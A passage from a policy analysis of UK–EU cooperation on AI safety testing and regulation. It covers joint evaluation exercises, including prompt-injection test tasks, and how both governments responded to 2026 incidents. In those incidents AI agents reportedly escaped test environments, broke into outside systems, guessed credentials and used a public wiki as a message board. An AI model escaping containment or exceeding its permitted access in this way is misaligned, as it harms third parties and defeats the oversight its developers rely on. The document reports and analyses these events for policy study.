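The code's treatment of loss of control helps to separate these explanations. The US government reportedly wanted no mention of existential risk in the Paris declaration, and Hugging Face wanted companies to concentrate on nearer-term problems. If the drafters had mainly been trying to please Washington or the industry, they would have had good reason to drop loss of control, or at least to make it optional. They kept it on the mandatory list, and it is one of the hazards Britain has stressed most. On the choice of hazards,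 the code is better evidence that the EU moved towards Britain than that both moved towards the United States.

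## Working ties between the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

AISI and the AI Office worry about many of the same dangers from the same models, so they have good reasons to work together. Their best-documented cooperation takes place inside an international network of ten members. AISI's agreements with the United States, Australia, Canada and Norway look more like partnerships between two institutes than its work with the AI Office does.

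### What the Oxford brief proposed

In a March 2025 policy brief, Thurnherr and colleagues divided possible ties between AISI and the AI Office into four levels. In collaboration, staff from both bodies solve a problem together. In coordination, each body adapts its work to fit the other's and avoid duplication. In communication, they share information without expecting each other to change anything. In separation, each works alone because the material is sensitive, priorities differ or cooperation would take more effort than it is worth.

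A single subject can require several levels of cooperation. AISI and the AI Office might jointly test a model that is already on sale, agree on how to report the scores and share the software for running the tests, while each keeps any test that involves weapons secrets to itself.

| Level | Main proposals | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Joint tests of released models, recognition of each other's results, a common register of AI incidents, researchers who rotate between the offices | Joint tests through the international network |
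| Coordination | Comparable measurements, clear policies on who tests which systems, a memorandum of understanding | Common guidance on testing, and shared-out tasks within the joint tests |
| Communication | Sharing test methods, incident reports and estimates of risk | Exchange of test methods in the network |
| Separation | Tests that need secret information or special access, and each side's own risk thresholds and foreign partnerships | AISI's tests of unreleased models, some of them with its American counterpart |

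Thurnherr and colleagues also suggested that the two bodies specialise. AISI might lead on new ways to test frontier models, while the AI Office standardises the methods and builds them into regulation.

Cooperation between the two bodies has advanced furthest in joint testing. Thurnherr and colleagues thought this would have to wait until the AI Office had a technical unit, since the office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. Four months later, the AI Office was running cybersecurity tests alongside AISI. The EU had begun to catch up with AISI, which had a long lead in testing capacity.

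The more ambitious proposals would require the two bodies to rely on each other's judgement, but AISI's accounts of the network describe no such reliance. They mention no shared incident register or rule about who tests which model. It is unclear whether AISI and the AI Office have a bilateral written agreement, which Thurnherr and colleagues recommended as a first step towards making the two bodies' results comparable.

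### The network and its new name

The American government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the network planned to work on the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (also called general-purpose models) and risk assessments for advanced systems, with the United States as its first chair. The EU and France are separate members, alongside Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

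In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members of the global AI safety network renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the change as one of a series that included AISI's own renaming. The British government explained the new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, saying that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. The announcement, which does not contain the word "risk", added that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI, which would bring jobs and help businesses grow.

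Five months later, by contrast, the British government described its agreement with Australia as a response to emerging threats from powerful AI. British ministers apparently chose their words to suit the partner. All ten members could accept the word "measurement" in the group's new name, including an American government that disliked talk of safety and an EU that had just written safety duties into law. The name is therefore weak evidence of what any of them feared.

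As coordinator, Britain promised to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed the first document that year, around a meeting in Seoul. The document advises outside evaluators on how to define what a test is for, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full capability and keep results comparable. This is useful to the AI Office because the EU code usually requires companies to have outsiders test their most advanced models. If evaluators in London and Brussels follow the same guidance, officials can at least compare their reports.

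### The joint tests

The network ran joint tests in November 2024, in February 2025 and again in the months before July 2025. The second covered language models in different languages. The third and largest covered agents, AI systems that plan a task and use tools to carry it out. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity.

The organisers cared more about how to test agents than about the scores. They had learned from the earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

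Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the job.
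- The user asks for something that could go wrong by accident. For example, the agent has to post some tweets from a file, and one of them includes a password. It should leave that one out or ask what to do.

People who knew each language marked every attempt as a pass or a fail, as did two other AI models. The agents did badly, with one model passing about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the other about 35%. The highest pass rates in an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, were about 99%, but the models and topics had changed too, so the results are only roughly comparable. English answers were slightly safer on average, but not in every category.

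The AI judges were unreliable. One disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%, and they were too lenient in most languages. A government that used models like these to check thousands of agents automatically would have missed much unsafe behaviour.

AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also records. They gave two open models hacking exercises from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Each team first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and then varied some settings, such as the token limit, the instructions and the tools. The AI Office also helped read the records of what the agents had done.

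Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. The most worrying finding was that the agents had run into faults in their virtual machines on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but a more reliable setup might have given higher scores.

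Such faults matter more to the AI Office than to AISI. If AISI publishes a score that is too low, it can correct the scientific mistake, but if the AI Office builds a case against a company on a flawed test, the company's lawyers will find the flaw. The AI Office therefore has its own reason to learn careful testing from AISI, whatever it thinks of British policy.

The exercise also shows that little of this cooperation is specifically between Britain and the EU. AISI worked with the AI Office the same way it worked with Australia, and Singapore did more than either to organise the part on fraud. The report does not list the United States, a member of the network, among the participants.

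### Shared evidence and shared people

AISI and the AI Office also draw on the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Experts nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD advised on the first full edition. The report makes no policy recommendations, so officials in London and Brussels can accept all of it and still disagree about what to do.

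The people behind the report are probably a more important link than its text. Bengio also chaired the group that drafted the EU code's measures for reducing technical risks. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, was the report's lead writer. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up AISI while advising the British technology secretary. Markus Anderljung, who wrote the history of British AI regulation with Ritchie and Rachman, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

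Marta Ziosi and Charles Martinet, who co-wrote the Oxford brief, also worked on the code. Ziosi, a researcher at Oxford, was a vice-chair, though Thurnherr and colleagues note that work on the brief began before her involvement in the code and was unrelated to it. Martinet, of the French Center for AI Safety, took part as an independent expert.

These careers help explain why the code's four mandatory risks so closely resemble British priorities. People who had spent 2023 and 2024 thinking about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control brought those concerns to their drafting work for Brussels. Their influence is easy to overstate, though, because the AI Act already mentioned weapons and loss of control, and many other people could comment on the drafts. The field is also fairly small, so almost any group of experts on frontier risk would have included somebody with a connection to AISI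 and somebody who had worked with an AI company.

The Oxford brief proposed a different kind of movement, in which AISI and the AI Office would jointly fund researchers who spend time in both offices. These researchers would keep each body up to date on the other's methods, whereas a former adviser brings what they knew when they left.

### AISI's written agreements

AISI has several agreements with other governments' institutes, three of them made or renewed in 2026.

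| Partner | Form and date | What the institutes planned | Staff exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Memorandum of understanding, April 2024 | Joint tests and shared research | To explore |
| Australia | Memorandum of understanding, May 2026 | Sharing information on frontier capabilities, research findings and good practice in testing | Possible |
| Canada | Partnership of 2024, renewed October 2026 | Common standards, more exchange of information, possibly coordinated tests | To explore |
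| Norway | Joint statement of intent, November 2026 | Sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of capabilities and risks | Not mentioned |

Britain's agreement with the United States had the most visible early results. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, which gave them information no outsider could have obtained. At the time, the AI Office dealt with the American institute mainly through the network and what both called technical dialogues.

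The Australian agreement focuses on cyberattacks. Ministers signed it as new AISI research showed models quickly getting better at complex attacks, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

Of the partnership documents, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) contains the most about secrecy. Under it, the two governments will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Three of AISI's four partners in the table belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but no EU country does. If AISI learned something about a model that was too sensitive to share through the network, it could therefore use established channels to tell the Canadian or Australian government, but not the EU.

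Norway is the exception. It is outside the EU but inside the single market, and it usually adopts the market's rules. British officials evidently did not see that as an obstacle. The two governments also agreed to explore cooperation on computing hardware and on AI for their armed forces, so testing is one part of a broader relationship. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) "does not create rights or obligations" in law. A similar text with the AI Office would commit Britain to very little, so fear of being bound would be a poor explanation for any reluctance to sign one.

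### What the November 2026 summit agreed

Andy Burnham met the EU's leaders in Brussels on 20 November 2026 for the second UK-EU summit since Brexit. The *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the European Union, 2026) calls the two sides "like-minded, strategically important partners, facing shared threats".

UK and EU leaders plan to launch a digital partnership early in 2027. It could cover AI safety, quantum computing, digital wallets and secure communications, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). The leaders have not yet settled its structure or what it will do. They want their societies to benefit fully from science and technology and to strengthen their democracies, "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy".

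In another passage, quoted by Edwicker (2026) in *FAQ*, a summary for the campaign group Best for Britain, the leaders refer to "the transformative potential of artificial intelligence for the global economy". They promised to promote safe and responsible development and use of AI as Britain prepares to take on the G20 presidency. This commitment appears next to one on closer coordination of macroeconomic policy, a very different subject from cyberattacks and weapons.

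The phrase about autonomy is the most informative part. At the same summit, Britain agreed to "dynamically align" (Edwicker's words) its food and drink rules with the EU's, updating them whenever the EU's change. Burnham was evidently willing to follow EU law where that would help exporters, but in digital policy both sides kept the right to make their own decisions. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) includes separate explanations of the deals on food, carbon markets and young people's visas, but not of the digital partnership, which was at a much earlier stage.

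However, autonomy concerns rules, so the phrase is good evidence that British and EU instruments will remain separate, but hardly any evidence of how either side frames AI risk. If anything, it is surprising that the list includes "AI safety", since Britain had removed "safety" from its institute's name the year before.

### A tester and a regulator

AISI depends on companies' goodwill, whereas the AI Office has legal powers over them. Suppose AISI discovers that an unreleased model is much better at attacking power grids than its developer believed. If AISI told the AI Office, the Office might ask the developer for documents or open an investigation. The developer might then refuse to give AISI access to its next model, because doing so could lead to a European fine.

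AISI has little room to take that risk. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from it in September 2026, with no European regulator involved.

Information might not flow easily from the AI Office to AISI either. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information obtained from companies. The Commission may share it with regulatory authorities outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. AISI has always said that it is not a regulator, so lawyers could dispute whether it would qualify even with such an arrangement. A company might also object if information that EU law had forced it to hand over reached the British government, which has close links to American intelligence.

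Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that the more people hold the details of a dangerous capability, the more chances a spy or hacker has to steal them. They expect the two bodies to define "incident" differently, so that a shared list of incidents would need a guide to interpreting it.

These obstacles explain much about the existing cooperation. The joint cybersecurity tests used public benchmarks and open models, which anyone can download, so no company had to give permission and neither AISI nor the AI Office had to reveal secrets. The Oxford brief likewise proposed joint tests only for models that had already been released.

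Still, the problem of goodwill is not absolute. Developers have continued to work with AISI even though it shares results with the American government, which showed in 2026 that it could stop a company from offering its best models to foreigners. That can cost a developer more than many fines would. Perhaps developers accept the sharing because they have to deal with Washington anyway, but they also have to deal with Brussels if they want European customers. A developer could also send AISI's findings to the AI Office as evidence that it had tested its model properly, and then AISI would not be breaking a confidence, though a developer with a bad result would be less keen to do so.

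### Measurement or framing?

Most of the joint work between AISI and the AI Office concerns how to measure models, which they can do without agreeing on which results indicate danger. The network's members have been open about this. In San Diego they agreed that an evaluator must decide what a test is for before running it, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. They did not try to agree on what tests should be for.

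They also left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing a test measures could lead to real-world harm. The content of a risk model is similar to that of a framing of AI risk. A risk model for hacking skill, for example, covers who might attack, what they would attack and who would suffer. British and EU officials could disagree on those points while accepting the same test score.

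Measurement still involves some value judgments, though. In the tests on fraud and leaks, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task because the file contained a malicious instruction. By counting that refusal as a failure rather than a success for safety, the participants agreed that an agent should be useful as well as safe. The members also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in English may fail elsewhere. This implies that Telugu speakers should get the same protection as English speakers, which is close to an argument about equal treatment. The members agreed to this in a body that Britain coordinates, ten months after Peter Kyle took bias out of AISI's remit.

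The network's third exercise covered fraud, which AISI treats as a priority and the EU code does not name, and leaks of personal information, which seem more like an EU concern. But the network avoids the subjects on which shared work might influence officials most. Canada's institute argued in 2026 that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's most serious concerns come from tests in these areas, and it is least able to share those tests with the EU.

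The joint tests have probably changed the framing of AI risk less than the drafting of the code did. A few people who knew the British debate helped decide which four risks every provider of advanced models must assess, and that decision now shapes what companies report to the AI Office. The tests have mainly given the office the skill to check those reports.

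## How London and Brussels reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents built by American companies got into outside organisations' computer systems, although their developers had meant to keep them inside tests. Britain and the EU both faced these incidents, so their reactions can show how far their framing of AI risk still differs, but two facts complicate the comparison. The best-known incident affected customers in the EU, which gave Brussels an obvious interest in it. The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers that August, on a date legislators had fixed in 2024, so it would probably have started questioning companies that autumn even if no agent had escaped.

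### Better hackers, then escaped agents

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. This soon raised questions about whether the EU had the expertise to supervise such systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, answered that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also helping, and Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos. By September ENISA was testing both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

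AISI also tested Mythos Preview. At that point neither Britain nor the EU could force a developer to hand over a model, and both relied on specialists to whom the developer had agreed to give access. The EU's first reaction to the new hacking capabilities therefore resembled Britain's voluntary approach.

The escapes became public from July. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing login details, which it treated as within the rules. The same month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents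 had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and researchers revealed that others had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May.

### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly through the AI Office. Cornelißen lists four main powers:

- **Article 91:** demand documents and answers from a provider
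- **Article 92:** evaluate a model, or have outside experts do it, and demand the access this requires
- **Article 93:** order a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it
- **Article 101:** fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing a request for information is enough on its own for a fine, wherever the company has its headquarters. But orders under Article 93 normally come after a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A recall would therefore usually follow a negotiation.

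The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI models its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. It opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post it had still been trying to fill in March 2025.

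On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests from the EU. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a preliminary step that might lead to a formal investigation.

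The August requests to 30 companies look more like the planned start of supervision than a response to the escapes. Borak pointed out that they followed several hacking incidents, but most of the companies had nothing to do with those incidents, and one of the two sets of questions was about copyright and transparency. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that in September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Virkkunen described the purpose of the requests broadly, as making sure that AI in Europe is "developed, released and used safely and transparently".

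### From a warning to a possible investigation

The Commission spoke more sharply on 11 September, the day the RubyGems attack became public. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. In extreme cases, he said, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers this the first time Brussels has publicly mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents. Market surveillance officials also speak of restricting, withdrawing and recalling dangerous toys, so Regnier was describing a loss of control in the terms of product law.

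These events also tested the duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI submitted a report about the Austrian wiki, though Regnier would not say when it had arrived. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Commission admitted that OpenAI had filed no report on the RubyGems attack, although the AI Act required one, according to Soares. Outside researchers, not the supervisor, revealed that attack.

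Despite this, the Commission insisted that it needed no new law. Five days after Regnier's warning, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for the "pacing" of frontier models in her annual State of the Union address, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. She proposed bringing the leading developers together to discuss it. The idea came from the industry, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay arguing for a slowdown. But when reporters asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Virkkunen also called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The EU argued that the AI Act makes companies assess and reduce risks under the threat of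 huge fines or bans, as AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) summarised it.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On the same day, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on the Act, that the office was asking providers about three topics. The first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

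According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the panel's experts were also worried, and told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their developers' objectives. The last concern would also fit AISI's research agenda.

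Virkkunen set out the EU's position most clearly in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. She said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. The AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

In November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. That concern extends well beyond the hacking, because a developer that can't see what its model is doing may not notice another escape.

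By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Critics wanted the EU to move faster. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office already had the legal powers but needed political backing, money and technical expertise. In November, campaign groups and researchers sent EU leaders an open letter calling for the full sequence of evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and for staff who could check companies' claims about their computing power and test results.

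### Does the AI Act apply before a model is on sale?

The Commission may have trouble using its powers, because the agents escaped during tests and some of the models involved were not for sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew wider attention to the resulting legal dispute.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover the escapes. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25). The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* likewise describes research and development before a model's release as "not subject to this regulation". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". He thought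 it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an agent's escape from a test counts as a company putting it into service.

Supporters of a broader reading give three different arguments, and they do not cover the same cases.

The first is about a model's effects in the EU. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then "has an impact on the EU market". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison helps explain why a regulator should act, but it is less helpful on whether the Act allows it to. Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market, and a model can affect the market without having been placed on it.

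The second argument is about risk management. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, including loss of control, applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, the AI Office could treat the escape as evidence that the company had assessed its risks badly during development, even if the escape itself was not an offence. Stanciuc's report suggests that officials are considering this approach, since the people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

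This works best for a model that the company later sells or already sells in some version, and is harder to apply to one that never leaves the company. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's technical report. Andrš argues that companies still cannot assume such models are out of scope.

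The third argument concerns internal use. According to Apollo Research, there is a case that the Act applies as soon as a developer deploys a system, internally or externally, or once people in the EU use its output. A model that writes code for a developer's staff in Dublin might therefore fall under the Act even if no customer ever sees it. The exemption for scientific research would not help the developer much, because it covers only systems made and used solely for research. But testing before internal use would still be exempt. The argument could therefore succeed if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for other work when it escaped, but probably not if they were still only testing it.

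The narrow reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better, at least for a model not yet in use. The risk management argument is the most promising of the three for the Commission, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell advanced models in the EU and must manage their systemic risk in any case. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that officials should check whether the two companies had kept their commitments under the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also warned that a provider could say it had shut down the model, so officials might do better to require safeguards for the future, such as limits on internet access.

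The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report similar ones in future.

Agents almost certainly count as AI under the Act. The European Commission says the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them. But legislators designed the Act around the moment of sale, a point Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, made to Soares when he called it "product legislation". The Commission now worries about dangers that arise before sale, so its description of the problem has changed more than the law it relies on.

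### Britain: tests first, then a clause

AISI doesn't have this difficulty because it tests unreleased models by agreement. Its work on simulated attacks and sandbox escapes already covered both parts of the problem, and it had investigated an incident in one of its own evaluations.

AISI could not demand an explanation from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents had shown safeguards against AI threats to be "entirely inadequate".

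In mid-October the government proposed legal powers for the first time since Labour's promised AI bill had stalled. It did so through a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services. Smith gives the fullest account of the clause, though a hostile one. It would work roughly as follows:

- **Who it covers.** If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both count as a critical supplier. This includes products built on open models. The developer can be in any country.
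- **What it allows.** Ministers could inspect the developer, test its systems and require it to test its own models. They could impose sanctions if it did not comply.
- **Where it stood in late October.** The government tabled it at the last stage for substantial amendments. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either the Commons or the Lords to scrutinise it.

If the clause covered open models, it would extend to developers who may not know that a British power company has built something on their model. Ministers could therefore acquire powers over a Chinese or American company that has never had a British customer, although those powers might be hard to use.

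Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on foreign models for its defence. In the week of the article, OpenAI's tools had helped to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think is used by 70% of websites. If developers respond to British inspections by delaying their models, defenders will get such tools later. This worry is reasonable, but it also supports giving British officials an early look at what the best models can do, because criminals who use open models would not have to wait for anyone's permission. Smith's argument about scrutiny is stronger, since powers this broad deserve more than one debate, especially when the government had warned against rushing an AI law.

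The clause might not have helped much with the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face is not essential infrastructure such as a power station, and nobody outside OpenAI was using the internal research model. Ministers could probably have applied the clause to OpenAI through another of its models that an energy company relied on. They might then have faced the same argument as the AI Office about whether powers over a product on the market extend to an unreleased experiment.

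### Cause, harm and remedy

The table compares how each side described the escapes and the jump in hacking ability. The British column draws on the government's October announcements about the bill and the letter AISI's directors sent Andy Burnham in November.

| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Attackers with better tools, and models that people may fail to oversee | Developers that do not have their advanced models under control |
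| Harm | Disruption of essential services such as hospitals and utilities | Breaches of organisations in the EU and effects on the EU market |
| Remedy | Testing by AISI, stronger cyber defences, and powers over developers that essential services rely on | Enforcement of existing duties, with fines and recalls in reserve |

British and EU officials described the cause in very similar terms. Virkkunen spoke of human "oversight and control", and six weeks later AISI's directors warned that AI could outpace people's ability "to oversee and control" it. Before 2026, an EU official would have been more likely to mention loss of control as one risk among many, but Virkkunen made it her main example. In another speech, she cited agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

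London and Brussels differed more on who was at fault. Regnier publicly blamed the companies. British ministers tended more to treat the models as a hazard to prepare for. According to the milder account of the new clause, they mainly want to learn from incidents. The British government also has good reason not to criticise the companies, because it needs their goodwill for its tests.

The EU and Britain also focused on different harms. The EU asked where its own organisations had been harmed, partly because an effect on the EU market would strengthen its legal case. Britain focused on hospitals and power supplies, which the agents had not attacked.

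Both also wanted an international agreement. Virkkunen was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Burnham planned to seek common safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency.

### Rights and compulsion

Press reports of the EU's statements about the incidents include no quotations about fundamental rights. Regnier and Virkkunen spoke of control, security, evaluation and monitoring, and officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic about much the same topics. The quotations alone prove little, because reporters writing about hacking would naturally choose lines about hacking. The questions are better evidence because they show what officials wanted to find out.

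An attack on a software platform has little to do with discrimination, so officials had no obvious reason to mention discrimination. The officials who had asked 30 companies about copyright and transparency in August were evidently still interested in more than security. The incidents show that the EU can discuss a frontier danger without mentioning rights, much as Britain does, but they don't show that rights have become less important elsewhere in EU policy.

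Britain moved towards compulsion, but the new clause would still leave it well short of the EU. The AI Act's duties apply automatically, but under the clause as Smith describes it, developers would have no comparable duty until ministers chose to act. The clause is also much narrower than the AI law that many of the government's critics want.

Each of the three answers was partly right. Persistence correctly predicted that Britain and the EU would act differently, since Britain relied mainly on technical experts and the EU on legal demands, though ENISA's tests and the British clause both blur the contrast. Convergence was right about the diagnosis but less so about coordination, because there is little sign that London and Brussels planned their responses together. Parallel movement correctly predicted that both would treat the incidents as a security problem. But neither London nor Brussels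 put much emphasis on the incidents as a reason to build more AI at home, and on loss of control both were moving away from Donald Trump, who had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax".

British and EU responses most likely resembled each other because officials were reacting to the same events. Agents had escaped control, so both groups became more worried about control, and neither needed to learn this from the other. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people opening umbrellas in the same rainstorm. Agreement of this kind may not last if the next shock affects only one side.

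## Fundamental rights and everyday harms

The EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties on hiring software, credit scoring and policing in the last week of July 2026, days before the AI Office gained the power to fine frontier developers. The EU's framing of AI risk had been most distinctive on everyday uses like these. Britain had no comparable duties, and a parliamentary committee soon told ministers that the country needed some.

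### What the EU postponed

The EU made the change through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus aims to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with problems in applying the Act.

Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, will now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. Duties for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, will now begin on 2 August 2028.

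Under the original timetable, a firm that sells software for ranking job applications would already have to examine its training data for bias, keep records and design the software so that a person could overrule it. Employers would have to tell applicants that they were using the software. These duties now start at the end of 2027, as does the requirement for public authorities to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments before using high-risk systems.

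The rest of the Act went ahead, with the general application date still set for 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank. The bans of February 2025, including one on software that infers employees' emotions, remained in force. The Omnibus also added new bans, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

Another change may help victims of discrimination. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A company can hardly tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it, and EU data protection law normally forbids companies from processing that information. The original Act made an exception for high-risk systems. A broader exception should make bias easier to find, but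 it will also lead more companies to hold sensitive data.

### The argument over delay

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it argued partly that the standards bodies were badly behind on the European technical standards, which give companies the easiest way to show that they comply with the high-risk rules. It also argued that the Omnibus would help competitiveness, as part of a wider simplification of digital law that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Mario Draghi had diagnosed Europe's economy in much the same way a year earlier.

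The practical argument justifies waiting for the standards, and the Commission first proposed roughly that. The duties would have started some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Legislators preferred a fixed timeline, set out in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies now know when the duties begin, but people affected by high-risk systems must wait until then even if the standards are finished early.

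Rights groups had objected before the Commission published its proposal. On 6 and 7 November 2025 they met Michael O'Flaherty, human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. They warned him about the simplification of AI rules, heavier lobbying by technology companies, and civil society groups running out of money. Their warnings don't answer the Commission's point about missing standards, but they explain why the groups distrusted a delay, since companies that have won one postponement can ask for another.

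### The liability proposal

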